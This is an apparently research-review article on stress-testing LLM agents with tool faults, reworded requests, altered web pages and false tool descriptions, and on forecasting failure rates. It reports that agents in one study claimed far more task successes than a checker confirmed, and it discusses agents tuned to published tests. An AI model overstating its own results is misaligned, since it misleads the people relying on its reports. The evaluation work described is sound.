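To test how changed surroundings affect an agent, researchers run it on a set of tasks, make a change such as renaming a data field or making a flight search fail, then run it again and compare the two success rates. Several groups published such experiments in 2026, and the results range from almost no effect to the loss of half the agent's score. Researchers have started with this simple comparison because nobody has a formula for how much damage such changes should do. Engineers have one for heat, which lets them calculate how much faster a component should age at 125°C than at 55°C.

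Part of that range comes from differences in what the researchers changed. Applied to the booking agent, the main kinds of perturbation look like this:

| What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | The customer types "need 2 move my fri flight, am pls" |
| Instructions and background | An outdated refund policy appears beside the current one |
| Tool names, descriptions and formats | The field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" |
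| Tool results | A search returns only half of the matching flights |
| Tool availability | The search times out |
| The screen | A pop-up covers the booking form |
| The rules of interaction | A button that used to need one click now needs two |

Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. A time-out normally produces an error message, whereas a list with half the flights missing looks complete.

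### Failed tools, new formats and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every unchanged task five times. The team then repeated the tasks with three changes, applied separately: tool faults with a probability of 20%, the medium preset of format changes, and reworded requests. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task to resemble casual typing, with typos, lower case and abbreviations.

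For each change, the robustness score is the ratio of two success rates, with a cap:

R = min(success rate with the change / normal success rate, 1).

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 72% with tool faults scores 0.9, the second rate divided by the first. Dividing by the normal rate separates robustness from skill, so a weak agent can score as well as a strong one. But the score doesn't show how often an agent fails. It is 0.9 both for an agent whose failure rate rises from 0% to 10% and for one whose failure rate rises from 50% to 55%, though an airline with a 10% limit on failures could use only the first.

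The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for an improvement that may be luck. If its success rate rises from 80% to 84% after the change, the ratio is 1.05 but the score is 1. The cap also lowers the average score, because it removes lucky gains but not unlucky losses. Suppose a change has no real effect, and chance makes the measured ratio 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half. The average ratio is 1, but the average score is 0.975. A score slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a change did any harm.

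Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and format changes. Their scores differed much more when requests were reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems a more serious problem than a casually typed request. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but it made several perform much worse on GAIA. The researchers attribute this to a booking agent having only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading rarely causes a large error. On the open web, the same misreading can start an entirely different search.

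GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, and robustness to faults and format changes showed no systematic relation to these levels. A relation would be hard to detect, though, when most scores are near the maximum. If the result held generally, testers could measure robustness on easy tasks, which are cheaper to run.

Agents may also have scored high on tool faults because few faults reached them. In the team's published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). At a nominal fault rate of 20%, the agent therefore sees a fault in about 2.1% of its calls. An agent that makes ten tool calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89% if there were no hidden retries.

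Rabanser and colleagues tested each kind of change at only one strength, so their results do not show how much more change a model could handle before it failed. They acknowledge that they tested only a small part of the changes agents meet in real use, and they call for benchmarks that generate a wider range.

They also found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The overall score averages robustness, consistency between runs, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness does not seem to be the main reason the score rose so slowly. Its fault and format components had little room to rise, and robustness as a whole did improve on GAIA. Consistency improved much less, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The slow rise in the overall score is therefore poor evidence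 that agents' tolerance of changed conditions has stalled.

### Websites with unfamiliar behaviour

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They built ten working imitation websites, including a shop, a calendar and a food delivery service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted every task on a clean version of the site and on six altered versions. A program checked milestones within each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The scores below are the average share of milestones reached, not the share of tasks completed.

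| Version of the website | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54.3% |
| Hidden clutter in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% |
| Text and buttons resized, tilted or moved | 45.8% |
| Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page does not say so | 26.2% |

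Computer science graduate students scored 100% on all seven versions, so the altered tasks were still solvable. Random failures added only a few steps to their work, raising the average from 7.0 on the clean sites to 10.3 when 35% of actions failed. That is close to the roughly 10.8 steps expected if a person repeats each failed action until it works.

The agents were far less efficient when buttons needed an unannounced double click. They averaged between 82 and 98 steps, up from between 49 and 80 on the clean sites. Bai and colleagues stopped every run after 100 steps, so many of the double-click runs must have hit the limit. More steps would probably not have helped most of them. In 96% of the double-click runs, the agent took exactly the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times.

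Agents also claimed more successes than they achieved, even on the clean sites, and the gap widened under every kind of stress. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as the checking program found. A business that relied on its agents' own reports would therefore have missed most of the damage.

A written notice about the double click raised the average score by only five percentage points, but the gain varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 28.9% to 39.0%, while GLM-4.6V rose from 20.5% to 20.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked fifth of the eight models on the clean sites but second with the notice, less than half a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ranking based on the clean sites alone would not have shown its ability to use the instruction.

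Bai and colleagues tested every change at one moderate strength, although their software allows other strengths. They also applied the changes one at a time, but a real website may have a slow server, a new layout and a pop-up on the same day.

### Desktops that only look different

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made the mildest changes. They made only cosmetic changes to the desktop in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, and then measured pass^3, or success in all three attempts.

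| Model | Average success, normal desktop | All three succeed, normal desktop | All three succeed, desktops partly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's fall was statistically significant. On net, it consistently solved 20 fewer tasks.

These figures understate the effect of the changes, because the altered condition combines one reused normal run with two runs on altered desktops. Claude's average success rate fell from 70.2% in the normal condition to 67.5% in the altered one. If the reused run was typical, Claude's success rate on the altered desktops alone was about 66%, a drop of about four percentage points instead of three.

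Repeating the task lowered the agents' scores more than changing the desktop did. On an unchanged desktop, GPT-5's pass^3 was 12 points below its average success rate, and it fell another four points when the desktop changed. Kimi lost 15 points from repetition and almost none from the cosmetic changes, perhaps because few of its successes were stable enough to disrupt. A tester who ran each version once could easily mistake variation between runs for an effect of the changed desktop.

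Removing the randomness in how a model generates text did not reliably solve the problem. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller models, pass^3 rose by about five points for two of them and fell by almost six for the third.

Rewriting the tasks to spell out what the scoring program would check helped more, raising GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of the failures on the normal desktop therefore came from reasonable interpretations of a vague request. If a tester makes a request vaguer while rewording it, the resulting failures may have little to do with the agent's tolerance for rewording.

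### Newer models and misleading information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) covers the newest models with published results. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks across several software applications and scores each run as pass or fail. None of these results cover OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, although *AgentFaultBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool faults, cites the documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol.

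In each version of a task, Xu and colleagues changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier in the conversation, or the description of the tools. They removed something from it, added something irrelevant, or made part of it wrong. Every agent faced all twelve resulting versions of every task. The table gives the averages over the twelve versions for five of the models and for all ten together.

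| Model | APEX-Agents: normal | APEX-Agents: changed | Toolathlon: normal | Toolathlon: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

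DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest normal score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when its surroundings were changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than 5% of its score, although the two models are one point apart on a general capability index. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant with only ten models.

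An agent's robustness on one benchmark also did little to predict its robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 kept almost all of its score on APEX-Agents but lost more than a quarter of its score on Toolathlon. A single tolerance figure for each agent may therefore not hold across different kinds of work. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because each agent ran each version of a task only once, and a single lucky or unlucky result could move its normal score by up to four points.

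A perturbation, by definition, leaves the task the same, and not all of these changes do. When Xu and colleagues removed necessary information from a request, the agent could succeed only by asking a simulated user for it. This was by far the most damaging change on Toolathlon. It tests whether an agent notices missing information and asks for it, a useful skill but a different one from coping with a renamed field. The average scores in the table combine the two skills.

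One analysis in the study tested how changes to the available tools affected Tencent's model Hunyuan-3-High. Adding a tool that did not exist lowered its success rate by four percentage points, removing a real one lowered it by five, and rewriting a tool's description so that it was false lowered it by 21. Each group had only about 20 tasks, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A call to a missing tool produces an error, while a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood what the tool does.

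Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after passing the normal version. In 27 of them, the agent gave no hint in its written reasoning that anything might be wrong. It did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that its instructions, background information or tools had been altered. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

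Success rates also don't measure how many tokens an agent needs to succeed. Under changed conditions, Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per success on average, but the median hardly moved because most successes took about as many tokens as before and a few took vastly more. An airline that limits spending per booking might count those few as failures.

### From light stress to heavy stress

A tester needs results at several levels of the same stress to find how much of it an agent can tolerate. Gupta defined levels up to 0.3 for both rewording and tool faults, but tested only up to 0.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% without rewording to 88.1% at level 0.2, which is a rise from five failures in 160 runs to 19. Most of the drop came between levels 0 and 0.1.

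Three points make a very rough curve, and these three do not measure increasing amounts of one thing. Level 0.1 replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. Level 0.2 adds irrelevant details, corrections partway through the request, and complete paraphrases. The fault levels have the same problem. Level 0.1 consists of time-outs, slow responses and empty results. Level 0.2 keeps the time-outs but replaces the other two with rate limits, incomplete results, outdated data and changes in data structure. If an agent does worse at level 0.2 than at level 0.1, it is therefore unclear whether the amount or the kind of disruption caused the drop.

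Gupta also tested some faults separately. Rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, looked the most harmful. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% with time-outs. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is five failures versus one, which could easily be due to chance.

*ToolRobustBench*, published in August 2026, comes closer to showing how reliability varies with the severity of a change, because it tests four kinds of change at three levels each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all the tasks when nothing had changed, so its failures after a change are easier to attribute to that change.

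| What changed | None | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| User's request | 100% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 51.0% |
| Runtime environment | 100% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 55.6% |
| Tool output | 100% | 66.1% | 62.5% | 41.7% |

The rows differ in how success falls as the changes get heavier. Changes to the tool interface reduce success only slightly, even at the heavy grade. Changes to the request have little effect at first but cut success almost in half as they get heavier. Light changes to tool output cut success by a third, and medium changes reduce it only a little further. Testing only at the light grade would have made Claude look almost equally tolerant of changes to the request and to the runtime environment. At the medium grade, it failed more than twice as often when the runtime environment changed as when the request did.

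The grades rank changes by strength but don't measure it, so a medium change to a request may differ in strength from a medium change to a tool's output. The ranking of models also depends on the kind of change. Averaged over the three grades, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 95.8% and GPT-5.4 mini 85.6% when tool interfaces are changed, but 31.9% and 50.3% when tool output is changed.

Tool faults are easier to grade because they can be ranked by frequency. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test with six levels, from no faults to a 50% chance of a fault at each eligible step. It uses the same random seeds for every method, so that none faces an easier set of faults. However, the same fault rate makes longer tasks much harder, because they offer more opportunities for a fault. At a 10% chance per step, an agent meets at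 least one fault in 19% of two-step tasks and 65% of ten-step tasks.

Experimenters can also grade stress by the number of changes they make within one task. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on multi-turn scientific tasks. The experimenters vary the number of perturbations and the turn at which each one appears, and they run every condition three times. Varying the turn is useful because an early error can affect more of the agent's later work than a late one.

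### The software around the model

The hidden retries in the Princeton experiments show that a developer can make an agent more tolerant of faults by changing only the software around the model. But more elaborate software is not always better. Gupta compared ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which also has the model review its failures and try again. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met (81%), and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). The samples are too small to establish that Reflexion is worse, but the results don't support the idea that extra self-review makes an agent more tolerant of faults.

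A stronger design would test several models on several scaffolds under identical faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this on a small scale, with two sizes of the open model gpt-oss, three scaffolds and 25 tasks. The faults come from a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that can delay, damage or block what passes through. The experimenters also run the tasks with the proxy off, and with it on but changing nothing. If those two conditions gave different results, the proxy itself would be disturbing the agent. According to the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", the larger model had no clear advantage.

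Faults can also occur between the model and its scaffold. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a system by Gou Tan and colleagues that creates such faults by modifying the model's responses. If the booking agent's scaffold receives a response with an altered flight number, the model has made no mistake, and only the scaffold can catch the error before booking the flight. Such a test measures the software around the model more than the model.

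### Which changes do the most damage

The robustness ratio puts the studies on a roughly common scale.

| Change | Study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, about 2% of calls visibly failing | Rabanser and colleagues | Close to 1 for most models |
| Medium format changes | Rabanser and colleagues | Close to 1 for most models |
| Hidden clutter in a web page's code | Bai and colleagues | 0.92 |
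| Cosmetic changes to a desktop (Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^3) | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 0.91 |
| Rewording at level 0.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Gupta | 0.91 |
| Web actions failing 35% of the time | Bai and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Pop-up windows | Bai and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Missing, irrelevant or wrong information | Xu and colleagues | 0.78 and 0.74 |
| Unannounced double clicks | Bai and colleagues | 0.48 |
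| Heavy changes to tool output (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | *ToolRobustBench* | 0.42 |

The table's order is approximate because the studies used different models, tasks and scoring. Still, changes that preserve meaning are near the top, and changes that make the agent's beliefs about its surroundings false are near the bottom. For example, an agent can read "flightNumber" as easily as "flight_number", but it does much worse when a click no longer has its usual effect.

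The studies' results seem to differ most on tool faults, which were almost harmless in the Princeton experiments, while Bai and colleagues found a clear loss from failed actions. The frequency of visible faults explains part of the gap, since it was about 2% in the Princeton experiments and 35% in Bai and colleagues' study. The type of fault probably matters too. In the Princeton experiments, 90% of the injected faults were explicit errors, such as time-outs and refused connections, and only 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty results. Agents appear to cope well with failures they can see, and the results for false tool descriptions also suggest this.

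Visibility cannot fully explain why agents fail. When the websites in *StressWeb* told agents in writing to double-click, most kept clicking once, and the average score was still only 31.3%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to habits learned in training, which the agents failed to revise when the page responded differently.

Studies also disagree about the effect of wording. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording separated the models more than tool faults or new formats did. In *ToolRobustBench*, all seven models did worse with altered tool output than with altered requests. The two results are compatible if the content of a change matters more than its location. Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of tool results but kept their meaning, and their rewordings kept all the original information. Damaging the content of a search result is a harsher test than either of these changes.

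Harsher tests also make it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the agent or the task. If a search result omits the only suitable flight and no other tool lists it, even a perfect agent will fail. Xu and colleagues used a second language model to check that every altered task still had a solution, but that model can make mistakes. Bai and colleagues had people do the tasks, which costs more but gives much better evidence. Without such a check, falling scores at higher stress levels may eventually reflect only how many tasks have become impossible.

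## Can an agent's tolerance be given as one number?

A perturbation test shows how an agent performs under stress the tester chose, but an airline wants to know how often the agent will fail on an ordinary day. Hardware engineers use a formula to estimate failures in normal use from failures under stress. A similar formula can work for agents when the changes are simple tool faults, but nobody has established one for most other changes. Even for tool faults, the tolerance figure depends on task length and the failure limit the tester picks.

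### Three ways to speed up a test

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, identify three kinds of acceleration that could apply to AI. They exclude faster ageing, the usual purpose of heat in hardware tests, because software usually does not age.

| Kind of acceleration | Example | Booking agent | What a forecast requires |
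|---|---|---|---|
| More task cycles | Drive a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20 | Run a month of bookings in an hour | Test requests that resemble real ones |
| Harder inputs | Give a face recognition system identical twins | Send requests with muddled dates | How often such requests occur, and how much more often the agent fails on them |
| Harsher environments | Test outside the conditions covered by the training data | Make a fifth of tool calls fail | How the failure rate changes with the fault rate |

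Running more tasks is the safest method because the conditions stay normal and the tester doesn't have to extrapolate. It is also easier for agents than for washing machines, since many copies of an agent can work at once. But repeated runs of the same task usually have the same result, so the tester needs new tasks, each with a reliable answer key. Rare failures also take many tasks to find. If one booking in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the tester needs about 30,000 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

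The other two methods produce more failures per run, but the tester must then work out what those failures imply for normal use. Hong and colleagues call this the key step and describe it as modelling the acceleration factor.

Pan and colleagues summarise one accelerated test of an AI system, published by Zakaria Faddi and others. The system was an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. The experimenters altered the pictures with two standard attacks, which add small changes designed to cause mistakes. They varied the strength and mix of the attacks, counted the misclassified pictures, and retrained the classifier as they went. A model that included the attack strength and mix tracked the discovery of errors better than one without them. Accuracy sometimes fell and then recovered during retraining.

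Like an accelerated life test, the test uses graded stress and a fixed definition of failure. But as Pan and colleagues describe it, it tracks the classifier's errors under attack and does not convert them into an error rate on ordinary pictures. The classifier also had no tools and no multi-step task.

### When ten times the faults means ten times the hazard

Tool faults are a good place to look for a conversion formula, because their frequency is easy to measure. Suppose a booking takes n tool calls. Each call hits a fault with probability f, and the agent recovers from a fault with probability r, perhaps by repeating the call. A call ends the run only if it hits a fault and the agent fails to recover, which has probability f(1 − r). If the calls are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the agent completes the booking with probability

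R = (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

Take a booking with 30 calls and an agent that recovers from 95% of faults.

| Share of calls with a fault (f) | Hazard per call | Bookings completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (test) | 1% | 74% |
| 2% (ordinary use) | 0.1% | 97% |

Ten times as many faults produce ten times the hazard, so the acceleration factor is ten. A tester who measured only the 74% success rate at the higher fault rate could divide the hazard by ten and correctly predict the 97% success rate at the original fault rate.

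The product f(1 − r) is a simple case of a model that Hong and colleagues propose for AI systems in general. They multiply the rate at which each type of disruption occurs by the chance that it causes a failure, then add up the products. That rate depends on the surroundings, while the chance of failure depends on the system. The airline could therefore find f in its own logs and use a stress test only to estimate r.

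Under this model, r is a better number to report than tolerance. With a failure limit of 5%, the agent above tolerates a fault rate of 10% on bookings that take ten calls but only 3.4% on bookings that take 30, even though its ability to recover is the same. If the tester instead measures stress as the expected number of faults per run, the agent tolerates about one fault at either length. Escobar and Meeker similarly warn that, for hardware, a poor choice of variables can create a strong interaction between two factors that would otherwise act separately.

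Estimating r precisely takes many faults. The 81% recovery rate of Gupta's simpler agents comes from only 47 faults, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 90%. If 2% of calls fail, an agent would complete 82% of 30-call bookings at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one. A larger test would narrow the range without needing many runs if the tester records every fault and its outcome. A hundred 30-call runs at a 20% fault rate would provide about 500 faults.

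The formula also holds only if tool faults are the only cause of failure. Suppose the agent misreads the airline's policy in 5% of bookings, however well the tools work. At a 20% fault rate, it now completes 70% of bookings. Dividing the whole hazard by ten gives a forecast of 3.5% failures in ordinary use, but the true rate is 7.8%, because the agent misreads the policy just as often when there are fewer tool faults. The tester can avoid this mistake by also running the agent with no faults and scaling down only the failures that the faults added.

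### When recovery gets harder

So far r has stayed at 95% whatever the fault rate f. That is unlikely if the agent recovers by repeating the call, since the second attempt can fail too. If the agent repeats a failed call once, and the repeat is as likely to fail as any other call, then r = 1 − f and the hazard per call is f × f = f².

Raising the fault rate from 2% to 20% now multiplies the hazard by 100. At 20%, the agent completes 29% of its 30-call bookings. From that result, a tester who assumed a tenfold increase in hazard would predict that about 12% of bookings fail in ordinary use, but the true rate is 1.2%.

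Testers can correct this kind of error. If the agent repeats a failed call up to m times, the hazard at fault rate f is f^(m+1), so the acceleration factor is the ratio of the two fault rates raised to the power m + 1. The inverse power relation for voltage has the same form. A tester who does not know how the agent retries can estimate the exponent by testing at several fault rates, as engineers do with several voltages.

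Clustered faults are a worse problem. Test software usually scatters faults at random, but a database that goes down may stay down for several minutes. Suppose that in ordinary use 2% of first attempts fail, and half of the retries also fail because the outage continues. Recovery drops to 50%, the hazard per call rises to 1%, and 26% of 30-call bookings fail. A tester who scattered the faults would forecast a failure rate of 1.2%, even with a perfect estimate of the exponent.

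The test would then be too optimistic, even though it used ten times the ordinary fault rate. To prevent this, the tester has to copy the length and timing of real outages as well as their frequency. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well agents recover when faults cluster. Gupta defined, but did not test, a heavy fault setting that includes cascading failures.

### The limit can decide the winner

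Even with a good scale of stress, two reasonable testers can rank the same agents differently. The figures below are invented.

| Share of tool calls failing | Agent A: runs that fail | Agent B: runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 9% | 14% |
| 20% | 22% | 17% |
| 30% | 45% | 22% |

Agent A is better when its tools work, but gets worse quickly as faults increase. Agent B makes more mistakes to begin with and is hardly affected by faults. Drawing straight lines between the measured points gives these tolerances:

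| Limit on failed runs | Tolerance of A | Tolerance of B | More tolerant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.108 | None | A |
| 15% | 0.146 | 0.133 | A |
| 20% | 0.185 | 0.260 | B |
| Twice the agent's own rate without faults | 0.108 | At least 0.3 | B |

The two lines cross at a fault rate of 15%, where both agents fail in 15.5% of runs. A has the higher tolerance under any fixed limit below 15.5%, and B has the higher tolerance under any fixed limit above it. The relative limit in the last row isolates the effect of the faults, but it allows B to fail in 24% of runs and A in only 10%. An agent can therefore improve its score under the relative limit by failing more often when there are no faults.

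These tolerances matter little to an airline where 2% of tool calls fail. At that rate, A fails in about 6% of bookings and B in about 12%, so A is the better choice whichever limit the tester prefers. B would be better only if the airline expected more than 15% of its calls to fail.

The tolerance figures are also imprecise. With 100 runs at each level, a measured failure rate of 14% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. B would have no tolerance at the 15% limit if its true failure rates were seven points higher than measured, and a tolerance of 0.3 if they were seven points lower. Tolerance is hardest to measure in the agents that stress affects least, because their curves are flatter and a small error in the failure rate causes a large error in where the curve crosses the limit.

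An airline can set a limit before the test by working out how many failures its staff could correct. Publishing the whole curve also lets someone with a different limit read off a different answer.

### Stress without a common unit

An agent with a tolerance of 0.2 for rewording and 0.1 for faults is not necessarily better at coping with rewording, because the two levels are not on a common scale. A fault level roughly matches the share of calls that fail. The published settings for level 0.2, for example, make 17.5% of calls fail. A rewording level has no such natural meaning, since Gupta calculates it by adding up weights for the kinds of change applied to a request.

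An agent's tolerance can't be measured by the size of the changes it withstands, because a small change can do more harm than a large one. When Xu and colleagues ranked their tool edits by size, the smallest, a rewritten description, was the most harmful. Ranking changes by the harm they do doesn't work in general either, because the ranking depends on the task. Across five models, changes to the written procedures were the most harmful on one benchmark, and changes to the user's request were the most harmful on the other.

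The same fault can put more stress on some runs than on others. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. In one type of fault, the agent tries to update a reservation and the tool reports success, although nothing has changed. The agent has the evidence it needs to catch the error before replying to the customer only if it reads the reservation again first. The paper also examined 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs, and afterward in the other 27.

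In the 17 runs, the agent had the contradicting evidence and still relied on the false information, while in the other 27 it acted before seeing any. Both count as failures for the customer, but a tester who wants to estimate recovery should report the two groups separately. The agent influences which group a run falls into by deciding when to check, so its habits change the stress it faces. This does not happen when a microchip is tested in an oven.

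The most promising common unit is how rarely a disruption occurs in ordinary use. The airline's records might show that one request in 100 contains contradictory dates and that one booking in 100 meets an outage longer than a minute. The airline can expect these two very different disruptions equally often. A tester could then report that an agent stays within its failure limit for every disruption that occurs in at least one booking in 1,000. However, this unit applies only to businesses with similar records, and it leaves out disruptions that have not happened yet.

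### Tasks that become harder

A perturbation is supposed to leave the task the same and solvable, but it can still make the task harder. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, random failures of web actions raised the number of steps people needed from 7.0 to 10.3. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of seven-step tasks and is equally reliable at each step of a longer task. It would succeed on about 86% of tasks with 10.3 steps. Four percentage points of its decline would then come from the extra steps, not from any loss of skill at handling each one.

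Stress can also have a larger effect on harder tasks. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) made tool calls fail with a probability of 10% or 30%. Scores fell noticeably even at 10%, and they fell most on tasks with more entries to fill in and more decoys. The formula for tool faults predicts part of this. A tolerance measured on easy bookings could therefore be too high for difficult ones.

A tester can measure how much longer the tasks become at each stress level by having people or a reliable program attempt them too and counting the steps required. The tester can then compare agents by failures per necessary step, or report easy and difficult tasks separately.

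### Several stresses at once

The airline's customers may write carelessly while its database is timing out, and testing each stress separately does not show how the two combine. In another invented example, an agent fails in 5% of runs under normal conditions, 8% with careless requests and 10% with tool faults. If the two effects added up, it would fail in 13% of runs with both. But the stresses might also interact, adding another 12 points for a total of 25%, because an agent that is unsure what the customer wants makes more searches and so meets more faults.

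The standard way to find interactions is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors. Four stresses, each on or off, make 16 combinations. Suppose a tester can do 800 runs. Testing one stress at a time takes five conditions, including the normal one, so each comparison is between two groups of 160 runs. In the factorial experiment, each stress is on in 400 runs and off in the other 400, so the tester gets a more precise estimate of each stress's average effect and can also measure the interactions.

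*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses this design on language models. It tests all 32 combinations of five prompt features, one in the system prompt and four manipulative styles in the user's message, on a fixed set of tasks. The same approach would work for agents, although each run would take longer.

On-off factors cannot show the shape of a curve, but adding levels quickly produces too many combinations to test. Four stresses at five levels each give 625 combinations. Pan and colleagues recommend space-filling designs, which spread a limited number of tests across the range of combinations. The tester then fits a surface to the results and uses it to estimate the failure rate between the tested points.

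Such a surface can give wrong predictions outside the tested range. Escobar and Meeker describe an analysis of light-emitting diodes in which adding an interaction between temperature and current improved the fit at high stress. When the analysts extended the model to normal use, it predicted shorter lives in normal use than in the test. An agent tester can avoid this by including many runs near normal conditions, where software is easy to test.

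A surface can still be reduced to one number. Gupta proposes the volume under it, which was 0.900 for the simpler type of agent and 0.875 for the one that reviews its own failures. This figure is easy to compare but hard to interpret, because the formula gives rare combinations of stress the same weight as common ones. An airline would do better to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

expected failure rate = Σ p(s) × F(s),

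where p(s) is the share of bookings made under condition s and F(s) is the failure rate there. Take agents A and B from the earlier example, and suppose that 90% of bookings involve no tool faults, 9% a fault rate of 10%, and 1% a fault rate of 30%. Agent A's expected failure rate is then 5.8% and B's is 12.3%. The result is a forecast for one airline instead of a general tolerance, and another airline can put its own conditions into the same formula.

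### New failures and trained agents

Heavy stress can cause failures that never happen in ordinary use. If half of all tool calls fail, an agent might collect so many error messages that it loses track of the customer's request. Counting those failures would make the forecast too pessimistic for an airline with a 2% fault rate, just as the overheated diodes distorted the forecast of normal diode life. The tester therefore needs to read the failed runs at each level and sort them by cause. If a new cause appears at the highest level, the tester can leave that level out of the forecast and keep it as a warning about extreme conditions.

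Agent testers also have less need for extreme stress than hardware engineers do, because they can run thousands of bookings in parallel at twice the ordinary fault rate. Cost and scoring, rather than time, limit how many they can run. Tests that do rely on heavy stress are subject to R. A. Evans's warning, cited by Escobar and Meeker, that an accelerated test may be "the only game in town" and still not be justified.

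Once a test becomes well known, developers can train an agent on the published perturbations, which will raise its tolerance score. Some of that improvement may be real, because an agent that has learned to check whether a change was saved will make fewer mistakes anywhere. But the agent may have learned only to recognise the particular faults in the test, and readers can't tell which happened from the higher score alone.

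There seems to be no direct evidence yet on agents trained this way. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closest evidence, which comes from a competition with 149 teams. The organisers ranked teams on a public test and again on a hidden one. In the planning part, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The planning results suggest that public scores can overstate performance while still ranking teams roughly correctly. They do not show how much of the gap came from tuning to the public test, since the hidden tasks may have been harder.

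Testers can guard against tuning by keeping some kinds of perturbation secret and replacing them regularly. New examples of a published kind are not enough, because an agent may have learned to handle that kind. If an agent handles published perturbations much better than secret ones of similar difficulty, the tester should base any forecast on the results for the secret ones.

### Checking forecasts against ordinary use

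Even with these remedies, evaluators still need to test whether a forecast is right. First, they stress-test several agents and publish a forecast of each one's failure rate in a particular job. Then the same agents do that job, with the same models and scaffolds, and someone counts their failures by the same definition. The evaluators also need records of the conditions the agents met, to tell whether a wrong forecast came from a bad formula or unusually difficult conditions.

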